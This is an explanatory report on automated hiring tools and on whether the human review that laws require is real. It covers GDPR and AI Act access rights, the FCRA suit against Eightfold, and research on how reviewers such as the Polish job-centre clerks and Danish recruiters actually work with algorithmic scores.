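Age claims are the most exposed to a change in federal policy. Congress addressed disparate impact in less detail in the age statute than in Title VII, so courts have had to interpret more general wording. In March, Lin drew support from the EEOC's longstanding view that the statute protects applicants. If the agency reversed that view, other judges might find the earlier position less persuasive, though they could still reach the same result from the statute's text.

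The claims against Workday under California law would continue even if the federal age claims failed, and the Illinois amendment separately bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring.

Private suits over these tools are still rare. According to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, one reason is that many applicants don't know that employers use AI software. State notice requirements could change that, but a notice that a company uses a tool doesn't show whether the tool or a recruiter rejected an applicant.

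## How can a rejected applicant find out whether a person decided?

A rejected applicant usually can't find out alone whether a person decided, because the employer and its vendor hold the records that would show it. The applicant has only the rejection email and the time it arrived. In the EU, applicants can demand a copy of their own data, which may include a hiring tool's score. In the United States, two applicants are suing to establish a similar right under a 1970 law on credit reports.

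### The records that show nominal review

Hiring software can record when a recruiter opens a file, how long it stays open and when the recruiter clicks "reject". If nobody opened an application before the rejection, it is very unlikely that anyone assessed it. An opened file is weaker evidence, because a recruiter can open a CV without reading it or leave it open during lunch. An investigator would then need other records, most of which could have innocent explanations.

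| Record | Sign of nominal review | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time each file stayed open | A few seconds per CV | The applicants plainly lacked a required licence |
| Times of the rejections | Hundreds in the same minute | The recruiter decided earlier and sent the emails together |
| What the screen displayed | The score but not the CV | The recruiter read the CVs elsewhere |
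| Reviewer's notes | The same words for everyone | Recruiters must choose a reason from a short list |
| Disagreements with the tool | Almost none | The tool is accurate |
| Reviewer's permissions | No way to change the result | A colleague changes results on request |

Suppose two recruiters each agree with the tool in 686 of 700 cases. One keeps each CV open for four seconds and writes nothing, while the other spends three minutes on each and notes facts the tool didn't consider. Their disagreement rates are identical, but the viewing times and notes make it fairly clear that the first recruiter only approved the tool's output.

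Most of this evidence is useful only when it covers many applicants. For example, 650 rejections at 10:42 are hard to explain as individual decisions. But under a right of access, applicants can get only their own data, so each would see a single rejection time, which doesn't prove anything by itself.

### What EU applicants can ask for

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to know about solely automated decisions and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main authority on that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

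A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the Court calls CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

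The information the agency gave CK also didn't match the refusal. It suggested that she had very good credit, although the actual profiling had found that she couldn't afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed the data about her, the formula and the value she received for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

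The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to know the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in terms that let them understand which data the system used. A company can't satisfy this by sending a formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

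For the applicant in 600th place, such an explanation might read, "You scored 41 out of 100. With two years' experience of managing staff, you would have scored 58." An applicant who had managed staff for five years would see that the model had not counted that experience.

If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. For example, a rank of 600th depends on the scores of 599 other people, which the employer can't simply send to the applicant but a regulator can check.

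The procedure can be very slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the Court of Justice's answer.

### When the employer claims that a person decided

Article 15(1)(h) guarantees an explanation only for decisions under Article 22. An employer that says a recruiter decided can therefore claim it owes no explanation, and withhold the information the applicant needs to check whether a recruiter did decide. UK applicants face the same problem, because Article 22C requires employers to provide information only about solely automated decisions.

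The general right to a copy of one's data applies whether a person or software made the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU treated CK's credit profile as data she could request, even though the agency had generated it. By the same reasoning, an applicant can ask for the score, rank or label that a hiring tool gave them. The Court also held in *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, that people can learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, but normally not which employees.

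A rejected applicant could ask the employer for their score and the dates on which anyone opened their file. If the employer's logs show a score on Monday, a rejection on Tuesday and nobody opening the file in between, its claim that a recruiter made the decision is very hard to believe. But an employer that doesn't keep such logs has no records to send.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, a hiring tool's score can itself be the decision if the recruiter relied strongly on it. The applicant can then claim an explanation of the score, even though a recruiter clicked "reject". But the applicant has to show that the recruiter relied on it that strongly, and the evidence is in the employer's logs.

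An employer might also give a false answer. CK had reason to doubt the credit agency because it told her that her credit rating was very good, yet she had been refused a contract costing €10 a month. An applicant told that they scored well but lost to stronger candidates would see no such contradiction.

Complaining to a data protection authority is therefore often more useful than a second request to the employer. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can obtain all the information it needs from the employer and the vendor, including records about other applicants. It can check whether the recruiter opened any of the 650 files, which no single applicant can do. But the applicant has to find an authority willing to investigate one rejection.

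### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU AI Act's Article 86 largely avoids the circularity. It covers decisions that an employer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk hiring tool, even if a person takes part. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must explain the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

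An honest employer might reply: "The tool ranked 700 applications. A recruiter read the first 50, and yours was not among them." That would fully answer the applicant's question. A less candid employer might write that its recruiters "use the tool as one source of information", which would be true whether they read every application or only 50. Article 86 doesn't entitle applicants to the logs that would show how many were read. An employer could also argue that it based its decision on the CV rather than the tool's output, but that argument is weak if nobody opened the CV.

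It is unclear when the right in Article 86 of the EU AI Act takes effect. The Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) says that this year's amendments kept this as the general date and postponed only some obligations and types of system, so an applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in employment. If no hiring tool legally counts as high-risk before then, Article 86 does not cover hiring tools until that date.

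Applicants would be safer assuming that the Article 86 right begins in December 2027, because employers will probably refuse earlier requests. Tools already on the market by that date may stay outside Article 86 for longer, as long as their design doesn't change significantly.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 15, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives applicants some similar rights over reports that employers obtain about them. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* describes the process for background checks. The employer tells the applicant about the check and gets written permission. If something in the report may count against the applicant, the employer sends them a copy and gives them time to respond before making a final decision. If the employer then rejects them, it must also send a notice.

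These duties depend on whether the employer used a "consumer report". Bloomberg Government points out that they can apply whether a recruiter, a fixed rule or a machine-learning model makes the decision. According to Fisher Phillips, a consumer report is a communication from a consumer reporting agency about matters such as a person's credit or character. An agency is a company that assembles or evaluates information about people to provide such reports to others.

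If a hiring tool's score counted as a consumer report, the employer in the 1,000-applicant example would have to send each of the 650 people ranked below 50th place a copy of their score before rejecting them. They could then correct mistakes while the job was still open, whereas European applicants usually ask for their data after being rejected. But the employer may not have the scores, because a vendor may hold them and refuse to release them, according to Mondaq.

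### The Eightfold suit

In January 2026 two rejected applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants for large employers. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* accuses the company of breaking that act and two California laws. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) summarises their case. They claim that Eightfold secretly rates each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5, partly from inaccurate or incomplete data scraped from other sources. They also allege that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before a person looks at their applications.

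The FCRA claim could succeed even if that last allegation were wrong. National Law Review explains that the plaintiffs don't have to prove bias either, only that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures. Damages are $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. If each of the 700 scores in the 1,000-applicant example counted as one wilful violation, a vendor could owe $70,000 to $700,000 for a single vacancy.

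Eightfold disputes both the facts and the law. The company says it uses only information from candidates and its customers, and doesn't "scrape social media and the like", according to Jacobs's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold argued in its April motion to dismiss that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports this view, arguing that a company selling database software doesn't become a reporting agency because its customers store personal data there.

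The comparison with a database is too generous to Eightfold, because its software evaluates applicants, and "evaluating" is one of the activities in the FCRA's definition of a consumer reporting agency. The company has a better argument if the software analyses only the application and the employer's own records. The employer would then be using a tool on information it already had, much as it uses a processor under the GDPR. If Eightfold adds facts about the applicant from elsewhere, it looks far more like a credit bureau.

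The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, leaned towards the applicants' view in 2024. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) reports the bureau's position that a company could be a reporting agency if it collected consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers. The Trump administration later withdrew this guidance, according to Jacobs, so the applicants have to rely on the statute.

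The case is now in federal court in California. Mondaq reports that the judge cancelled an August hearing and chose to decide the motion to dismiss from the written arguments, but had not yet ruled. Defeating the motion would only let the applicants continue their case. If a court eventually agrees that such scores are consumer reports, employers' duties will have applied all along, including to people they have already rejected.

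Even then, the FCRA wouldn't require an employer to disclose whether anyone opened an application. Applicants would get the score and a chance to correct the data, but they would have to infer from those what the recruiter did.

### Who can enforce these rights

| Right | What the applicant can learn | Can a human decision remove the right? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: copy of personal data | Score, rank and other data about them | No | The applicant and data protection authorities |
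| GDPR: Article 15(1)(h) | How the tool reached its result | Yes, unless the score is itself the decision | The applicant and data protection authorities |
| AI Act: Article 86 | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | Not by itself | Market surveillance authorities; no express right to sue |
| US: FCRA | The report, before a final decision, if scores count as reports | No | The applicant and public authorities |
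| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | The tool's role, within 30 days of the rejection | Yes, if the employer rebuts the presumption | The attorney general only |

A US applicant who sues may also obtain records through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. After the judge in *Mobley* certified the age claim, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected the case to move on to discovery about the group it covered. An applicant must first have a plausible claim, and the case may still end without showing whether a person decided. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether AI played any part.

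Colorado's presumption addresses this problem most directly by making the employer prove independent review, but applicants can't enforce it themselves. In New York City, many employers publish no notice, so an applicant may not know there is a tool to ask about.

Applicants can overcome part of the problem by pooling their data. If 30 people rejected for the same job each requested their data, they could compare scores and rejection times. If a recruiter had rejected all 30 in the same minute, there might be an innocent explanation, but the group would have much better grounds for asking a regulator to inspect the other 620 files.

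## Does human review change the outcome?

The laws on automated hiring assume that a recruiter who spends several minutes on a rejected applicant's file, and can change the result, will correct the tool's mistakes. Most research suggests that reviewers do this badly, although a few studies of real workplaces have found that they improve the results.

### The assumption behind 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about people's role in government decisions that use algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared the role these documents give people with research on how people actually use algorithms.

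He concluded that people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong, often following inaccurate advice and rejecting accurate advice. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

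The ICO, Colorado and California all distinguish meaningful review from a token gesture by some combination of the reviewer's authority, understanding of the tool and attention to other evidence. The judges in Green's evidence already had full authority to override the algorithm. Green also cites evidence that explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. If Green is right, an employer could meet all of the regulators' criteria and still get no better decisions.

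Green also argues that requiring human review can do harm by making a flawed tool look safe. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when the public raised concerns. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen the system. Similarly, a hiring software vendor can advertise its model as better than recruiters and then tell a court that recruiters make the decisions.

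Much of this evidence comes from courts, police forces and experiments with members of the public, so it applies only indirectly to recruiters. Green also reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that helped them decide which families to investigate.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the effect of human review with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Half made hiring decisions and half made lending decisions.

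Earlier, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. For the hiring version, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The professionals knew the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved.

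One group of 460 professionals chose without a tool. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 used a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Professionals who used neither model tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model showed no such tendency, and those who used the discriminatory model favoured men. The fair model did not remove bias based on nationality.

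The participants often departed from the software's recommendations. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated person only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Some of these departures favoured the kind of candidate the participant had said they preferred. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model, but they departed from the recommendations so often that they earned no more than the group without a tool.

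The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The experiment's task of adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job, and its table of six characteristics leaves out most of what a recruiter could use to spot a mistake. The "fair" model still used age, which employment law often protects. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that professionals will correct a bias, even after a warning, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would notice that a model had misread a CV.

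### Polish clerks and the jobseeker score

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. The software calculated a score from 24 pieces of data, including age, gender and disability, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. About 30 per cent of people ended up in the third group, which job centres offered little help. Clerks could accept or refuse each result, but early statistics indicate that they changed just under 1 in 100.

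The clerks had the formal authority that many laws require, but most lacked the time to consider the results in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The Platform Work Directive addresses the fear of repercussions by protecting reviewers from dismissal and discipline.

The clerks were agreeing with flawed software. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work.

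The override figure still warrants some caution because practice varied between offices, and in some of them the score was only one part of a broader assessment. Clerks also entered some of the data by matching people's answers to preset options. A clerk who wanted a different result could perhaps have chosen a different option, and this would not have appeared in the statistics as an override.

Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. Campaigners, the state audit office and the human rights commissioner criticised it, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have specified in law which data the software could use. The government then decided to abolish the scoring by December 2019.

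### What recruiters report

There seems to be no comparable public figure for how often recruiters override hiring tools. Employer surveys instead cover how much AI decides without human review, and their results conflict. O'Bannon reports in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* that 65 per cent of 1,000 US hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before human review. In a survey covered by CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6 per cent said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

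The wording may explain much of the gap. In the second survey, a separate 19 per cent said AI screened out some candidates using rules set by humans, and managers in the first survey may have counted this as automatic rejection. Both surveys come from companies that help people write CVs, and neither company verified the managers' answers.

For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. Nearly all felt that they controlled hiring decisions, yet many rarely checked the software's output. One recruiter moved the 15 per cent of applicants that an AI agent approved to the next stage "almost blindly", but still felt in control because she had given the agent its instructions. Another said she didn't have to double-check the applicants her filter removed.

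The second habit matters more to applicants because an interviewer may notice that the software approved an unsuitable person, but never meets the suitable people it filtered out.

These recruiters also used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews for hiring managers. One said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. This complicates legal tests that depend on whether a reviewer considered information other than the tool's output. A manager who reads an AI summary alongside an AI score has looked at more than the score, but may not have seen anything the applicant wrote or said.

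The sample was small and included only people willing to discuss their use of AI, so it can't show how common these habits are. Some participants may also have overstated how careful they were. Surati and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI recommendations influenced people's choice of candidates, but its participants were not human resources professionals.

Recruiters may leave a tool unchecked even if they don't trust it. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* cites a 2026 report by the hiring platform Greenhouse, in which only 21 per cent of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

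### Forty-one seconds per application

A recruiter who must review 700 scored files in an eight-hour day, without a break, has about 41 seconds for each. At 240 words a minute, the recruiter could read about a fifth of an 800-word CV in that time, with none left to compare it with the score or write down a reason.

The average job opening received about 242 applications in 2025, according to IT Brew. A recruiter who reviewed them all in one eight-hour day would have almost two minutes for each. The cybersecurity company Huntress receives between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role. At 2,000, the recruiter would have about 14 seconds for each.

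An employer can meet two of California's three conditions for human involvement, training and authority, before the recruiter opens any files. The third requires the recruiter to analyse the score together with other relevant information for each of the 700 files, which a recruiter who reads only a fifth of a CV has hardly done.

In Colorado, scheduling a recruiter to review 700 files in an eight-hour day, or about 41 seconds per file, would undermine an employer's claim that the recruiter had enough time to decide independently. A reviewer handling a rejected applicant's request must consider the available primary evidence, usually including the CV, which would also take more than 41 seconds.

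### Why a low override rate can mean a good tool

A reviewer may rarely override a tool because the tool is usually right. The table shows four reviewers of a tool that wrongly rejects or advances 14 of 700 applicants.

| Reviewer | Results changed | Tool's errors corrected | New errors added | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Finds every error | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
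| Changes 14 results at random | 14 | Probably none | About 14 | About 27 |
| Finds 10 errors but also reverses 3% of correct results | 31 | 10 | 21 | 25 |

The second and third reviewers both override 2 per cent of results, but one removes every error and the other almost doubles the total. The fourth finds most of the tool's mistakes but still leaves the employer with more errors than with no review. The tool was right about 686 people, so even a small tendency to reverse correct results adds more errors than the reviewer can correct.

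Reviewing gets harder as tools improve. Green points out that organisations adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. A good tool may also make reviewers less attentive, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, describe Dell'Acqua's research, in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

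Poland's override rate of just under 1 per cent is troubling because other evidence showed that the tool was poor. An inspector who found a similar rate at an employer would need to know how often the tool was wrong before drawing the same conclusion.

### Conditions in which review helps

Kaya and Bogers found better results in their own study. They analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a tool suggested 100 people from a CV database. Recruiters could consider or ignore these suggestions, and could then search the database themselves before choosing whom to contact. They ignored the suggestions for 37 per cent of vacancies.

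The researchers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. The tool's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the tool reached 0.81, and those who combined its suggestions with their own searches reached 0.85. The ratio rose at each stage as recruiters went from glancing at people in a list to opening their CVs and contacting them.

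Jobindex did not assign vacancies to the two methods at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of jobs recruiters chose to use the tool for. The company doesn't know who was hired, and a more equal ratio doesn't prove that recruiters contacted better candidates. One of the researchers also works for Jobindex. But the gap between the tool alone and either group of recruiters is large, and the study covers more than two years of real work.

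The Jobindex recruiters had two advantages over the recruiter with 700 files. They opened only about 24 CVs per vacancy on average, and they could search for people the tool had left out. The ratio was 0.79 among the people they contacted from the tool's list and 0.88 among those they found by searching afterwards.

Reviewers may also do better if they reach a view before seeing the score. Green, who is otherwise sceptical, cites experiments in which this improved how people worked with algorithms. The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026) describes an example at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, which received 178 applications for an IT job. Staff narrowed them to about a dozen, and then the staff and an AI agent each picked their top candidates. The two lists differed, and the agent preferred glossy applications with implausible achievements, which staff suspected AI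 had helped to write. Staff might have been more impressed by those applications if they had seen the agent's list first. This one anecdote doesn't establish who would have done the job best.

A reviewer can also help by using information that the tool lacks, such as an applicant's explanation, over the telephone, of a gap in their CV. A reviewer who just rereads the same six fields can help only by predicting better than the model. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study thought they were better at judging an applicant's particular circumstances, but the experiment gave them little information that the model didn't have.

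An employer can compare a hiring tool's choices with those of human reviewers on a sample of candidates. IT Brew reports that the consultancy West Monroe ran an AI sourcing tool alongside its own manual selection for six months. The tool left out candidates whom the reviewers preferred, so the company worked with the vendor to adjust it. Correcting the tool can help every later applicant, not just the one whose result a reviewer overrides. However, West Monroe adjusted the tool to match its reviewers' preferences, so the tool would also reproduce any biases they had.

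### Proposals to make review effective

Better records are the easiest improvement to require. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* proposes that employers keep enough information to reconstruct what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed and where human judgement entered the process. Such a record would show if a recruiter spent only 41 seconds on each file, but not whether the recruiter was right when they disagreed with the tool.

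Requiring records can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with a score if disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Green mentions that some agencies require staff to justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, and suggests that researchers test whether this helps. It might prevent careless overrides, but if approving a score takes one click and rejecting it takes a written paragraph and a manager's signature, a busy recruiter will usually approve it. An employer could avoid this by asking for a short reason in both cases.

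Others propose minimum conditions for review. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's oversight article into a checklist, which includes whether overseers have suitable training and whether the vendor has built mandatory human steps into the system. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) treats nominal review as weak evidence of control unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system. These conditions would rule out the worst arrangements, including the one in Poland. But the US judges in Green's survey had authority and other information about each defendant, and they still tended to override the algorithm in harmful ways.

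Regulators could instead require employers to show that their reviewers catch mistakes. Walter (2023) proposed this in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, adding that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. In hiring, it is hard to know what counts as a mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a hiring example in which one of the outcomes is the later job performance of the people hired. But an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have performed.

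An employer can test whether reviewers catch the tool's mistakes by planting factual errors. For example, it could delete one job from the data the tool extracted from each of 20 CVs, mix these with 200 correctly scored CVs, and count both the errors the reviewer finds and the correct results they reverse. A reviewer who finds only four of the 20 errors is not an effective safeguard, whatever their title or training. This test doesn't measure whether reviewers notice bias, which is harder to see in a single file.

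Audits of outcomes are better suited to finding bias. Green proposes them as part of a larger change. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to publish evidence that it improves decisions and that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. Private employers have no equivalent democratic process, but a regulator could require the same evidence from them.

An audit should cover the final choices as well as the tool's scores. New York City's bias audits test only the tool, so the Joint Research Centre's "fair" model might have passed a gender audit while the professionals using it still made biased choices about nationality. Comparing groups' results before and after human review would show whether the reviewers reduced or increased the disparity.

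Outcome audits can't fully replace individual review, because a tool can treat every group equally and still misread one person's CV.
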